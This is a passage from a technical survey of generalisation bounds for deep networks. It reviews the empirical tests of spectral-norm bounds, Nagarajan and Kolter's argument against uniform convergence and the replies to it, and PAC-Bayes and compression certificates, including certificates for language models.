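| Spectral bound, initial weights as reference | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.91 | −0.33 |
| Spectral bound, zero reference | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.26 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.46 |
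| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The spectral measures did worse than chance at predicting which of two trained networks had the larger generalization gap. One had a Kendall's τ of −0.58, so it ordered only about 21% of the pairs correctly, and the results on SVHN were similar. The correlation was negative for each of the seven training choices, including dropout and learning rate. For example, raising the dropout rate usually reduced the gap but increased the norms.

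Depth was the largest problem because deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalization gaps but larger products of spectral norms. Jiang and colleagues also tried a variant based on the L-th root of the product, multiplied by L, which changed the correlation for depth from −0.91 to +0.91. The correlations for the other hyperparameters stayed the same, since the variant orders networks of equal depth exactly as the product does. Its Ψ was still negative, at −0.22, so depth explains only part of the failure.

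Jiang and colleagues also scored each measure in a way that ignores the direction of its relationship with the generalisation gap. The spectral bound scored higher than the other norm-based measures they compared it with, though most of its score came from depth. So the spectral norms do reflect something about how a network generalises, but in this collection larger values went with smaller gaps.

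Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to averaging, arguing that a theory should not fail badly in any setting it is meant to cover. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying learning rate, depth, width, data set and sample size, with ten random seeds per setting. A measure's sign-error for two settings that differ in one choice is the share of network pairs whose generalization gaps it orders wrongly. Its robust sign-error is the worst value over all such comparisons.

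All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 100%, meaning that for each measure, there was at least one comparison that it got wrong on every seed. This standard is severe and does not distinguish spectral measures from the rest. On average, the spectral measures again did poorly, while the path norm and some sharpness measures did well. As a group, norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did.

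Some rankings are also hard to test. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the gaps differed by less than the noise of a 10,000-image test set. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained, because width barely changed the gap.

Both studies are limited as tests of the 2017 theorem. Their networks were small by today's standards and classified small images. Dziugaite and colleagues' spectral measures combine the product of spectral norms with Frobenius norms, as the PAC-Bayes bound does, whereas R_A uses (2,1) norms. A poor ranking does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the gap lies below the bound, but it is evidence against the idea that the bound explains why one trained network generalises better than another.

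### Norms that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how the bounds change with the sample size n. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes. They used SGD with learning rate 0.1 and batch size 1, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule makes the networks comparable, because γ = 10 then gives at most 1% margin errors at every sample size.

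The test error fell as n^(−0.43), close to the usual 1/√n. But the Euclidean distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, both the 2017 bound and the PAC-Bayes spectral bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

The individual rates roughly account for the total. Suppose the growth of the product is spread evenly over the five layers, so that each spectral norm grows as n^0.2.

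1. The ratio of a layer's distance from initialisation to its spectral norm then grows as n^(0.4 − 0.2) = n^0.2.
2. The numerator of the bound is the product of spectral norms times a combination of these ratios, so it grows as n^(1 + 0.2) = n^1.2.
3. Dividing by √n leaves n^0.7, close to the measured n^0.68.

The even split is a simplification, since the first layer's norms grew fastest.

With 16 times as much data, the factor 1/√n falls to a quarter of its earlier value, but a numerator growing as n^1.18 rises about 26-fold. The bound therefore grows to 6.6 times its earlier value, while the test error falls to about 30% of its own. For the bound to fall as fast as the test error, the numerator could grow no faster than n^0.07. The norm limits therefore changed with n, although the 1/√n rate requires them to be fixed.

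A different reference point would not solve the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on independent samples, and the distance between the two solutions also grew with n, at a similar rate. If two solutions are a distance D apart, any reference chosen in advance is at least D/2 from one of them. Even two runs on the same sample, with the data in a different order, ended up farther apart as n grew.

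These distances are a poor guide to what the networks compute. Nagarajan and Kolter interpolated linearly between the weights learned on two different samples and found that the test error stayed the same along the whole path. SGD therefore explored a larger region of equally good networks when the sample was larger, and a bound based on distance grows with the size of that region.

### Larger margins, other widths and larger batches

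Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurements with other choices. The table lists the fitted rates, and its last column shows how the bound would change at each rate if the sample were 16 times larger.

| Setting | Bound | Test error | Bound with 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) | 6.6 times as large |
| The same, with γ set to the median margin | n^0.48 | n^(−0.43) | 3.8 times as large |
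| Width 128 | n^0.94 | not given | 14 times as large |
| Width 2,000 | n^0.79 | not given | 8.9 times as large |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) | 0.53 times as large |
| One hidden layer, width 50,000 | n^(−0.07) | n^(−0.35) | 0.83 times as large |

A larger γ helps only a little. Setting γ to the median margin, which grew as n^0.2, reduces the growth from n^0.68 to n^0.48. But half of the training examples then have margins below γ, so the training term of the bound is about 0.5.

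Larger batches made a bigger difference. With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell as the sample grew, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that larger batches put less noise into the weight updates, so the weights move less in ways unrelated to the task. The growth of the bounds at batch size 1 therefore depends on how SGD is run and is not a general law about spectral norms.

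Larger batches improved the bounds' trend with n, but the bounds ranked the batch sizes incorrectly. At a fixed sample of 16,384 examples, larger batches made the bounds about two orders of magnitude smaller, while test error rose slightly. Jiang and colleagues found the same negative correlation for batch size on CIFAR-10.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained with squared loss, because cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding larger scores and might therefore cause the weights to grow. Squared loss has its minimum at a finite distance from the initial weights. When they trained until this loss reached 0.05, the distance from initialisation still grew as n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as n^0.315, while the test loss fell as n^(−0.38). By the same rough calculation as before, the numerator grows as about n^0.6 if the margins do not change, which is enough to cancel the factor 1/√n.

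Bounds that use Frobenius norms measured from zero also depend on norms that grow with the sample size n. For a network of width 256, the distance of the weights from zero grew as n^0.42 once n exceeded 8,192. In wider networks, the random initial weights make up most of this distance, which hides the growth until n is large compared with the width.

The trend was less alarming in the later comparison by Dziugaite and colleagues, who used samples of 6,250 to 50,000 images. They wrote each measure as √(C/n), where C depends on the trained weights, so a measure increases between the smallest and largest samples only if C grows more than eightfold. Most of the measures fell with n, as the generalisation gap did. The exceptions included the product of Frobenius norms, which sometimes increased, mostly for shallow and narrow networks. These results do not contradict the earlier study, because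 the networks were convolutional and used batch normalisation. A measure that falls with n may also fall at a different rate from the gap.

Nagarajan and Kolter used these measurements to argue that the difficulty lies in uniform convergence itself, and they proved this for particular examples.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how far small changes in training alter a measure when they hardly affect the test error. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on samples of 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Their main example is the path norm, which had done well in the earlier rankings:

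| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as n grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | stays near 0.1, falling and rising |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The three test-error curves were similar, so the trend in the path norm reflects the optimiser at least as much as the data. Dividing by the margin did not remove the effect.

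Zhang and Louis also scored each measure by how much it varies between runs with nearly the same test error, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. Path norms and spectral distances varied strongly, while parameter counts barely varied. Stability alone is weak evidence that a measure is useful, though, because training does not change a parameter count.

One possible reply is that a good measure ought to respond to the optimiser, because optimisers affect generalisation. Zhang and Louis accept this where the optimiser changes the predictions, and object only to measures that change when the predictions do not. Their clearest case is a network with normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. They prove that a suitable schedule of learning rates and weight decay can inflate these weights without changing the network's function at any step of training.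 Jiang and colleagues, and Dziugaite and colleagues, had merged the normalisation layers into the preceding weights before computing any norms, which should remove most of this freedom to rescale the weights.

*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2025) uses the 2017 spectral complexity to track training progress. It plots test error against this norm for convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Early in training, the curves for different sample sizes followed the same declining power law, and each curve later departed from it. The norm at which test error was lowest grew with the sample size, so growing norms need not be a symptom of poor training.

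D'Amico and colleagues explain the growth in norms with a perceptron, a linear classifier, that learns labels produced by another perceptron. In the version they can solve analytically, the best weight norm grows in proportion to the sample size n. At that norm, the ratio of the test error to the error of a simple baseline rule falls as 1/√n. The baseline's error also falls as 1/√n, so the test error falls roughly as 1/n. In this model, the norm grows because more data justify more confident scores. The margins grow with it, so dividing by the margin would remove at least part of the effect. They plot only the norm, so their result explains why norms grow but does not show that the full bound has the wrong trend.

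Newer ranking experiments remain unfavourable to spectral norms. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) pairs a sharpness measure with a complexity measure to test whether together they explain differences between networks. The plain norm of all the weights worked well under suitable training conditions, but the path norm and the spectral norm were less consistent across settings. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes products and sums of spectral norms in a benchmark whose test inputs come from a different distribution than its training inputs. The 2017 theorem assumes the two distributions are the same, so it gives no guarantee there.

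There is less evidence from large language models. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) tracks ten pre-training runs of models with about 3 billion parameters, some of which overfitted. It measures the stable rank of the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's internal vector into a score for each possible next token. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and the PAC-Bayes spectral bound increases with it. It stayed at about 15 to 20 and did not distinguish the runs that overfitted from those that generalised, because a few singular values were much larger than the rest. The effective rank, another summary of the singular values, distinguished them only for models trained with the optimiser Muon. This comparison covers one factor of the bound in one matrix, and leaves out the product of spectral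 norms and the margin.

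## Objections to uniform convergence and bounds of other kinds

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that in some learning problems no choice of norms can fix spectral bounds, because even the smallest class that contains the trained predictors is too large for uniform convergence. Each reply to this theorem drops one of its premises. Other researchers bound the error of a compressed or randomised network instead, and some of their bounds are well below 1.

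### The smallest possible class

Fix a data distribution and a training algorithm, and write h_S for the predictor that the algorithm returns on the sample S. Choose a collection T of typical samples, such that a random sample belongs to T with probability at least 1 − δ. Let H contain h_S for every S in T and nothing else. Nagarajan and Kolter's "tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound" is the smallest number t for which some choice of T gives

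| (test loss of h) − (average loss of h on S) | ≤ t for every h in H and every S in T.

H contains only the networks that training produces on typical samples, so no other class that contains those networks can give a smaller bound. A norm-based bound uses a much larger class, all networks within certain norm limits.

The condition still compares each predictor with every sample in T, including samples it was not trained on. One may leave out a fraction δ of all samples, but must leave out the same ones for every predictor, and the proof relies on this restriction.

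### A linear classifier with a harmless flaw

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z has D coordinates, each Gaussian with variance 32/D, so its length is close to √32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1, which gives the weights

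w₁ = 2n·u on the signal part and w₂ = y₁z₁ + ⋯ + yₙzₙ on the noise part.

The theorem requires D to be somewhat larger than n. For example, if D = 1,024·n, then D is about 10 million for 10,000 examples.

| Input | Signal adds to the margin | Noise adds to the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | random, standard deviation about 1 | about 4 |
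| Training example with z replaced by −z | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

Each training example's noise vector is one of the terms of w₂, so it adds ‖z‖² ≈ 32 to that example's margin. A new noise vector is nearly orthogonal to w₂. The classifier therefore makes no training errors, and its test error is about 0.00003, the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below −4.

Now take a sample S and negate the noise part of every example, keeping the signal and the label. Call the result S′. The classifier h_S gets every example in S′ wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has exactly the same distribution as S, and this makes it impossible to exclude such samples from T:

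1. Let δ ≤ 1/4. A random S falls outside T with probability at most 1/4, and so does S′.
2. With high probability, h_S has test error below a small ε and misclassifies all of S′.
3. The failure probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one sample S satisfies everything at once. Both S and S′ are then in T, and h_S is in H.
4. The test loss of h_S is at most ε and its average loss on S′ is 1, so t is at least 1 − ε.

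The theorem covers the ramp loss for every margin γ between 0 and 1. The true generalisation gap is at most ε, while any two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the same holds for bounds that give each predictor its own value, and for PAC-Bayes bounds.

The result also applies to the method behind the spectral bounds. Twice the Rademacher complexity bounds the gap in both directions, because flipping all the random signs does not change their distribution. Any class fixed in advance that contains the typical outputs must therefore have an average complexity close to 1/2, the maximum for ramp losses, regardless of the norm limits or reference matrices chosen.

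A norm calculation gives the same result. The weight vector has length about 6√n, so the usual linear bound, ‖w‖B/(γ√n), is about 34/γ for every n. As in the experiments on MNIST, the norm grows with the sample size and cancels the factor 1/√n.

### From the linear example to networks

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons to separate two classes that lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5) as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. To build the bad sample, they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again preserves the distribution. The network misclassified the whole bad sample, even when trained on more than 60,000 points. This part of the argument is empirical, because there is no known formula for the trained network.

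Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a decision boundary that is simple at large scale, which is why the network generalises, but that has tiny fluctuations around the training points, which make uniform convergence bounds fail. This is harder to test on real images because the argument needs a transformation that turns one sample into an equally likely one that the network gets wrong, and there is no obvious transformation of this kind for photographs.

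Nagarajan and Kolter note that their results do not rule out that uniform convergence works when gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. They set that case aside because unregularised networks also generalise.

### One-sided bounds

The large gap in the proof arises because the loss on S′ is 1 while the test loss is almost 0. A bound on test error only needs to exclude the reverse, a test loss far above the training loss. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) observe in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that the theorem does not rule out one-sided bounds. Every predictor in H has test loss at most ε, so its test loss exceeds its training loss by at most ε on any sample.

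However, that one-sided bound is circular because it relies on the small test error it is meant to prove. A useful one-sided bound would need a proof that treats the two directions differently. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques bound both directions, and that making them purely one-sided is not trivial.

### Replacing the predictor with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reject the premise that the class must contain the trained predictor h itself. They introduce a surrogate Q, a simpler predictor that behaves much like h, and split the gap of h into three parts:

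gap of h = (test loss of h − test loss of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training loss of Q − training loss of h).

Uniform convergence only has to handle the middle part. In the linear example, one can take Q to be the classifier without w₂. It has margin 4 on every input and is the same for every sample, so its class has one member. A Gaussian tail bound shows that the remaining parts are at most 0.00003, the amount the noise adds to the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this surrogate and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains only part of the result, and use other arguments for the rest.

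Their own classification example uses inputs of 2d random bits. The learned classifier errs only on inputs that are not in the sample but whose bitwise complements are. Its test error is at most n/2^(2d), but it misclassifies nearly the whole complemented sample, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and averages over all ways of filling them in. With 100 bits per input and 10,000 examples, their bound on the gap is about 0.14 for k = 20 and 0.00013 for k = 30.

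If the surrogate Q does not depend on the sample, uniform convergence is trivial for it, but bounding its training loss is then as hard as the original problem. Negrea and colleagues point out this tautology themselves.

### Restricting the class to predictors with zero training error

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro keep the trained predictor but let the class depend on the sample. They study linear regression with noisy labels, a few informative features and a huge number of very weak "junk" features. The smallest-norm predictor that fits the training data exactly uses the junk features to fit the label noise. This barely affects its predictions on new inputs, so its test loss approaches the noise variance σ², which is the lowest possible value.

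Negating the junk features produces an equally likely sample on which the predictor's loss is about 4σ². The two-sided gap is therefore at least 3σ², even for the smallest class, so bounding it cannot prove that the test loss is σ². For the class of all predictors with norm up to that of the trained one, the gap grows without limit.

Zhou and colleagues then consider only the predictors that fit the given sample exactly. The troublesome predictor has loss 4σ² on the negated sample, so this restriction excludes it. Among exact fits whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the worst test loss tends to α²σ², so a norm 10% above the minimum raises the limiting test loss by at most 21%. Theorists have long restricted classes to exact fits in problems without label noise.

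Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs of any covariance. If a weight vector fits the sample exactly and has length at most a, its test loss is at most

(1 + a small term) · a² · E‖x‖²/n.

This is the square of the familiar bound aB/√n for linear functions, with a leading constant of 1. The constant matters because the bound has to approach σ² itself. The earlier bound for smooth losses has the same form, but Zhou and colleagues put its leading factor at 200,000·ln³(n).

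Growing norms are not a problem here. Suppose σ² = 0.5, the true weight vector has length 1 and E‖x‖² = 100. If the data have many more weak directions than examples, the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly has length at most about 1 + σ√(n/100).

| n | Length of the smallest exact fit | Bound on test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 72 | 0.51 |

The length grows almost ninefold, while the bound falls towards the optimum of 0.5. Koehler and colleagues need Gaussian inputs for their proof and leave the question open for other distributions.

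### What remains of the objection for spectral bounds

Neither reply works for a bound that uses only norms and margins. In the linear classification example, reversing the sign of w₁ and multiplying w₂ by 1.25 leaves every training margin at about −4 + 40 = 36. The weight vector is 22% longer, 7.35√n instead of 6√n, but the classifier now gets more than 99.9% of new examples wrong.

A valid bound proportional to (norm/margin)² must be at least about 1 for the reversed classifier, and therefore at least about 0.67 for the learned one, whose test error is 0.00003. This applies to the spectral bound for zero margin errors, even with ideal constants, because the spectral norm of a linear classifier is the length of its weight vector. Unlike in the regression problem, where a slightly longer weight vector does slightly worse, a slightly longer one here can be wrong almost everywhere.

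The surrogate approach is still possible, but it requires a specific simpler network and an argument that this network behaves like the trained one. A product of spectral norms supplies neither the network nor the argument. The theorem also does not establish how often real networks resemble the example. The growth of norms on MNIST is consistent with the example, but the regression results show that norms can grow for other reasons.

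### PAC-Bayes certificates for randomised networks

A certificate is a bound that someone can compute for a particular predictor. Most of the useful ones for deep networks cover a modified network. Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds in 2017 for networks with random weights by training them to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly, as Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, recount. Such a network draws fresh weights from the posterior distribution for each prediction, and the certificate covers its average error over those draws:

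average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n) ).

The spectral PAC-Bayes bound uses noise only to prove a bound for the noiseless network, and that noise has to be chosen for the worst case. A certificate for the noisy network itself does not require this worst-case choice. One can also centre the prior on a network trained on a separate part of the data, which makes the KL term small.

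Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, set aside a fifth of MNIST to train the prior and obtained a final KL divergence of 4.7. With about 35,000 examples left for the bound and δ = 0.01, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.015. The randomised network had a test error of 0.82% and a certificate of 2.28%. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 11.3% and 14.0%. The small KL divergence means that nearly all the learning took place on the data set aside for the prior, so the certificate is close to an ordinary test on held-out examples.

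*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) places the prior on data distributions instead of weights, so the number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Its error bounds for six image-classification architectures are at most 10.3%. For the deep convolutional ones, the bounds are between 8.8% and 9.4%, which is informative but about ten times the test error of 0.8% to 1.0%.

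### Certifying the trained network itself

Bazinet and colleagues transfer certificates from a modified network to the original. They train a surrogate for which a good bound exists, then count how often it and the trained network predict different classes on unlabelled images. Whenever the trained network errs, either the surrogate errs too or the two disagree. Hence

error of the trained network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

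This resembles the decomposition of Negrea and colleagues, but it relies on a measurement instead of an argument that the two predictors behave alike. The table shows the resulting bounds, which hold with probability 99%, for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Bound on the error of the trained network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound, no surrogate | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
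| Bound from a partition of the input space, no surrogate | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate with compressed weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomised surrogate (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The norm-based bound is a 2023 result by Galanti and colleagues, not the 2017 spectral bound. Random guessing among ten classes gives 90% error, so the partition-based bound is almost uninformative.

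The quality of the surrogate limits the other bounds. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate has a certified error of at most 20.2%, and its disagreement with the original network adds 14.9 points. The best result comes from the simplest surrogate, a network trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the remaining examples, and its bound involves no measure of complexity.

Testing a network directly gives a still tighter bound. If it makes 50 mistakes on 10,000 labelled images not used in training, the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate is 0.69% at 99% confidence. Certificates from surrogates need fewer labels but are no tighter than the bound from a labelled test set. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) likewise builds its certificate for a fixed network from held-out error, agreement and stability. It notes that the strongest computable certificates for deep networks have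 mostly come from PAC-Bayes and compression.

Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they trained to classify product reviews. They used a loss with a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. The surrogates' trainable parts fit into about two kilobytes.

### Compression bounds for language models

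Compression bounds count bits. If a fixed code describes a predictor in b bits, the bound for finite classes gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

test loss ≤ training loss + √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n) ).

The method depends on finding a description of the network that uses far fewer than 16 bits per weight. The guarantee applies to the network reconstructed from that description.

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and their training data consist of dependent tokens. For these models the bound has a different form. Let C be the length of the code in nats (the number of bits times ln 2), divided by the number of training tokens. Apart from a small confidence term in C, the gap is at most

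C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C,

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures the variation of the loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applies a bound of this kind to models that grow in step with their training data, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. It stores the weights in reduced precision, at about 4 bits each. With 20 tokens per parameter and V ≈ 50,000, this gives C ≈ 0.14 and a gap of at least 2.0 nats, even without the Σ term. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so such a bound can be informative but remains loose.

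Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, shorten the code by describing how a model learned instead of what its weights are. A student model generates candidate training batches from its own distribution, using a shared random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one of the candidates so that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on the selected batch, and the process repeats. The code records only the index of each selection, which takes about 10 bits if the teacher has to look through about 1,000 candidates and almost none when the two models agree. Anyone with the starting student, the seed and the selections can rebuild the final student exactly.

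The code length is close to the sum over all steps of the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it does not depend directly on the number of weights. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, it is roughly 1 bit per parameter. In the formula above, 1 bit per parameter gives C ≈ 0.035 and a gap of about 0.64 nats before the Σ term, less than a third of the value for 4 bits.

Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for billion-parameter language models, better even than the bound for an idealised 4-bit version that loses no accuracy. As the models grow, the code length per parameter falls as a power law and the bound improves, which is the correct trend. When a model sees the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the bound is best after about one pass and then worsens, as one would expect if the model starts to memorise.

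The certificate covers the student, not the teacher trained on real data. Computing the code length also requires running the teacher and student side by side, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The alternative, compressing finished weights, needs no new training run.

Other compression arguments describe a smaller object than the weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised prompt, the text given to a fixed model. There are about 50,000¹⁰ possible prompts of 10 tokens, and the logarithm of that number, which enters the bound, is about 108. The paper uses an informative prior to reduce this term further when data are scarce. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the P concepts that a model uses out of a dictionary of m. For n examples and losses up to 1, the main term is of order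 √(P·ln(em/P)/(2n)), which is about 0.05 with 1,000 concepts from a dictionary of 100,000 and a million examples. The theorem adds penalties for what the concepts fail to capture and rests on two assumptions about the concepts.

### Bounds for one network or one training step

A covering number assigns the same complexity to every function in a class. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each function its own. They fix a prior distribution π over functions before seeing the data, and define the pointwise dimension of f at radius ε as

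ln( 1/π(functions within ε of f) ).

If the prior π spreads its mass equally over the members of an ε-cover, every f has at least one member within ε, so its pointwise dimension is at most the metric entropy. A better prior can make the pointwise dimension much smaller for the functions that training finds. The simplest bound has the same form as the one-cover bound. Up to constants and a confidence term, the generalization gap of f is at most ε + √(pointwise dimension/n), with the best ε chosen for each f.

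For fully connected networks they turn this into a bound of order

√( (1/n) · sum over layers of (input width + output width) · d_eff ),

up to logarithms. Here d_eff is the effective dimension of the layer's inputs on the data, a soft count of the directions that those inputs occupy. The earlier low-rank bounds need weight matrices of low rank, but this one only needs activations that lie near a low-dimensional space. For five layers of width 1,024 and 60,000 examples, the leading term is 1.3 if d_eff is 10 in every layer, and it falls below 1 if d_eff is less than 5.9.

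In Li and Xu's experiments, larger networks had smaller values of the complexity measure, and most layers of a residual network on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank close to zero. The measure therefore scales better with network size than a parameter count or a product of norms. But the bound in the unconditional theorem depends partly on activations over the unknown data distribution, so nobody can compute it from the sample alone. The version that uses only the training data needs an extra condition relating activations on the training data to those on the distribution, and Li and Xu leave verifying that condition as an open problem.

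Rana and colleagues tie the complexity to the optimiser by considering all the updates that SGD or Adam could make from a batch of examples at a fixed point in training. They apply Rademacher complexity to the errors in the estimated gradient along those updates. If the batch is fresh and the loss is smooth enough, a small complexity guarantees that this one step lowers the test loss by at least a certain amount. They use estimates of the complexity to switch between SGD and Adam. When they fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.3-70B, switching reached a lower loss after 100 updates than either optimiser alone. The guarantee does not extend to a finished network that has seen the same data many times. The gradient-descent results with a 1/n rate do cover the final network, but only at widths far beyond those in use.
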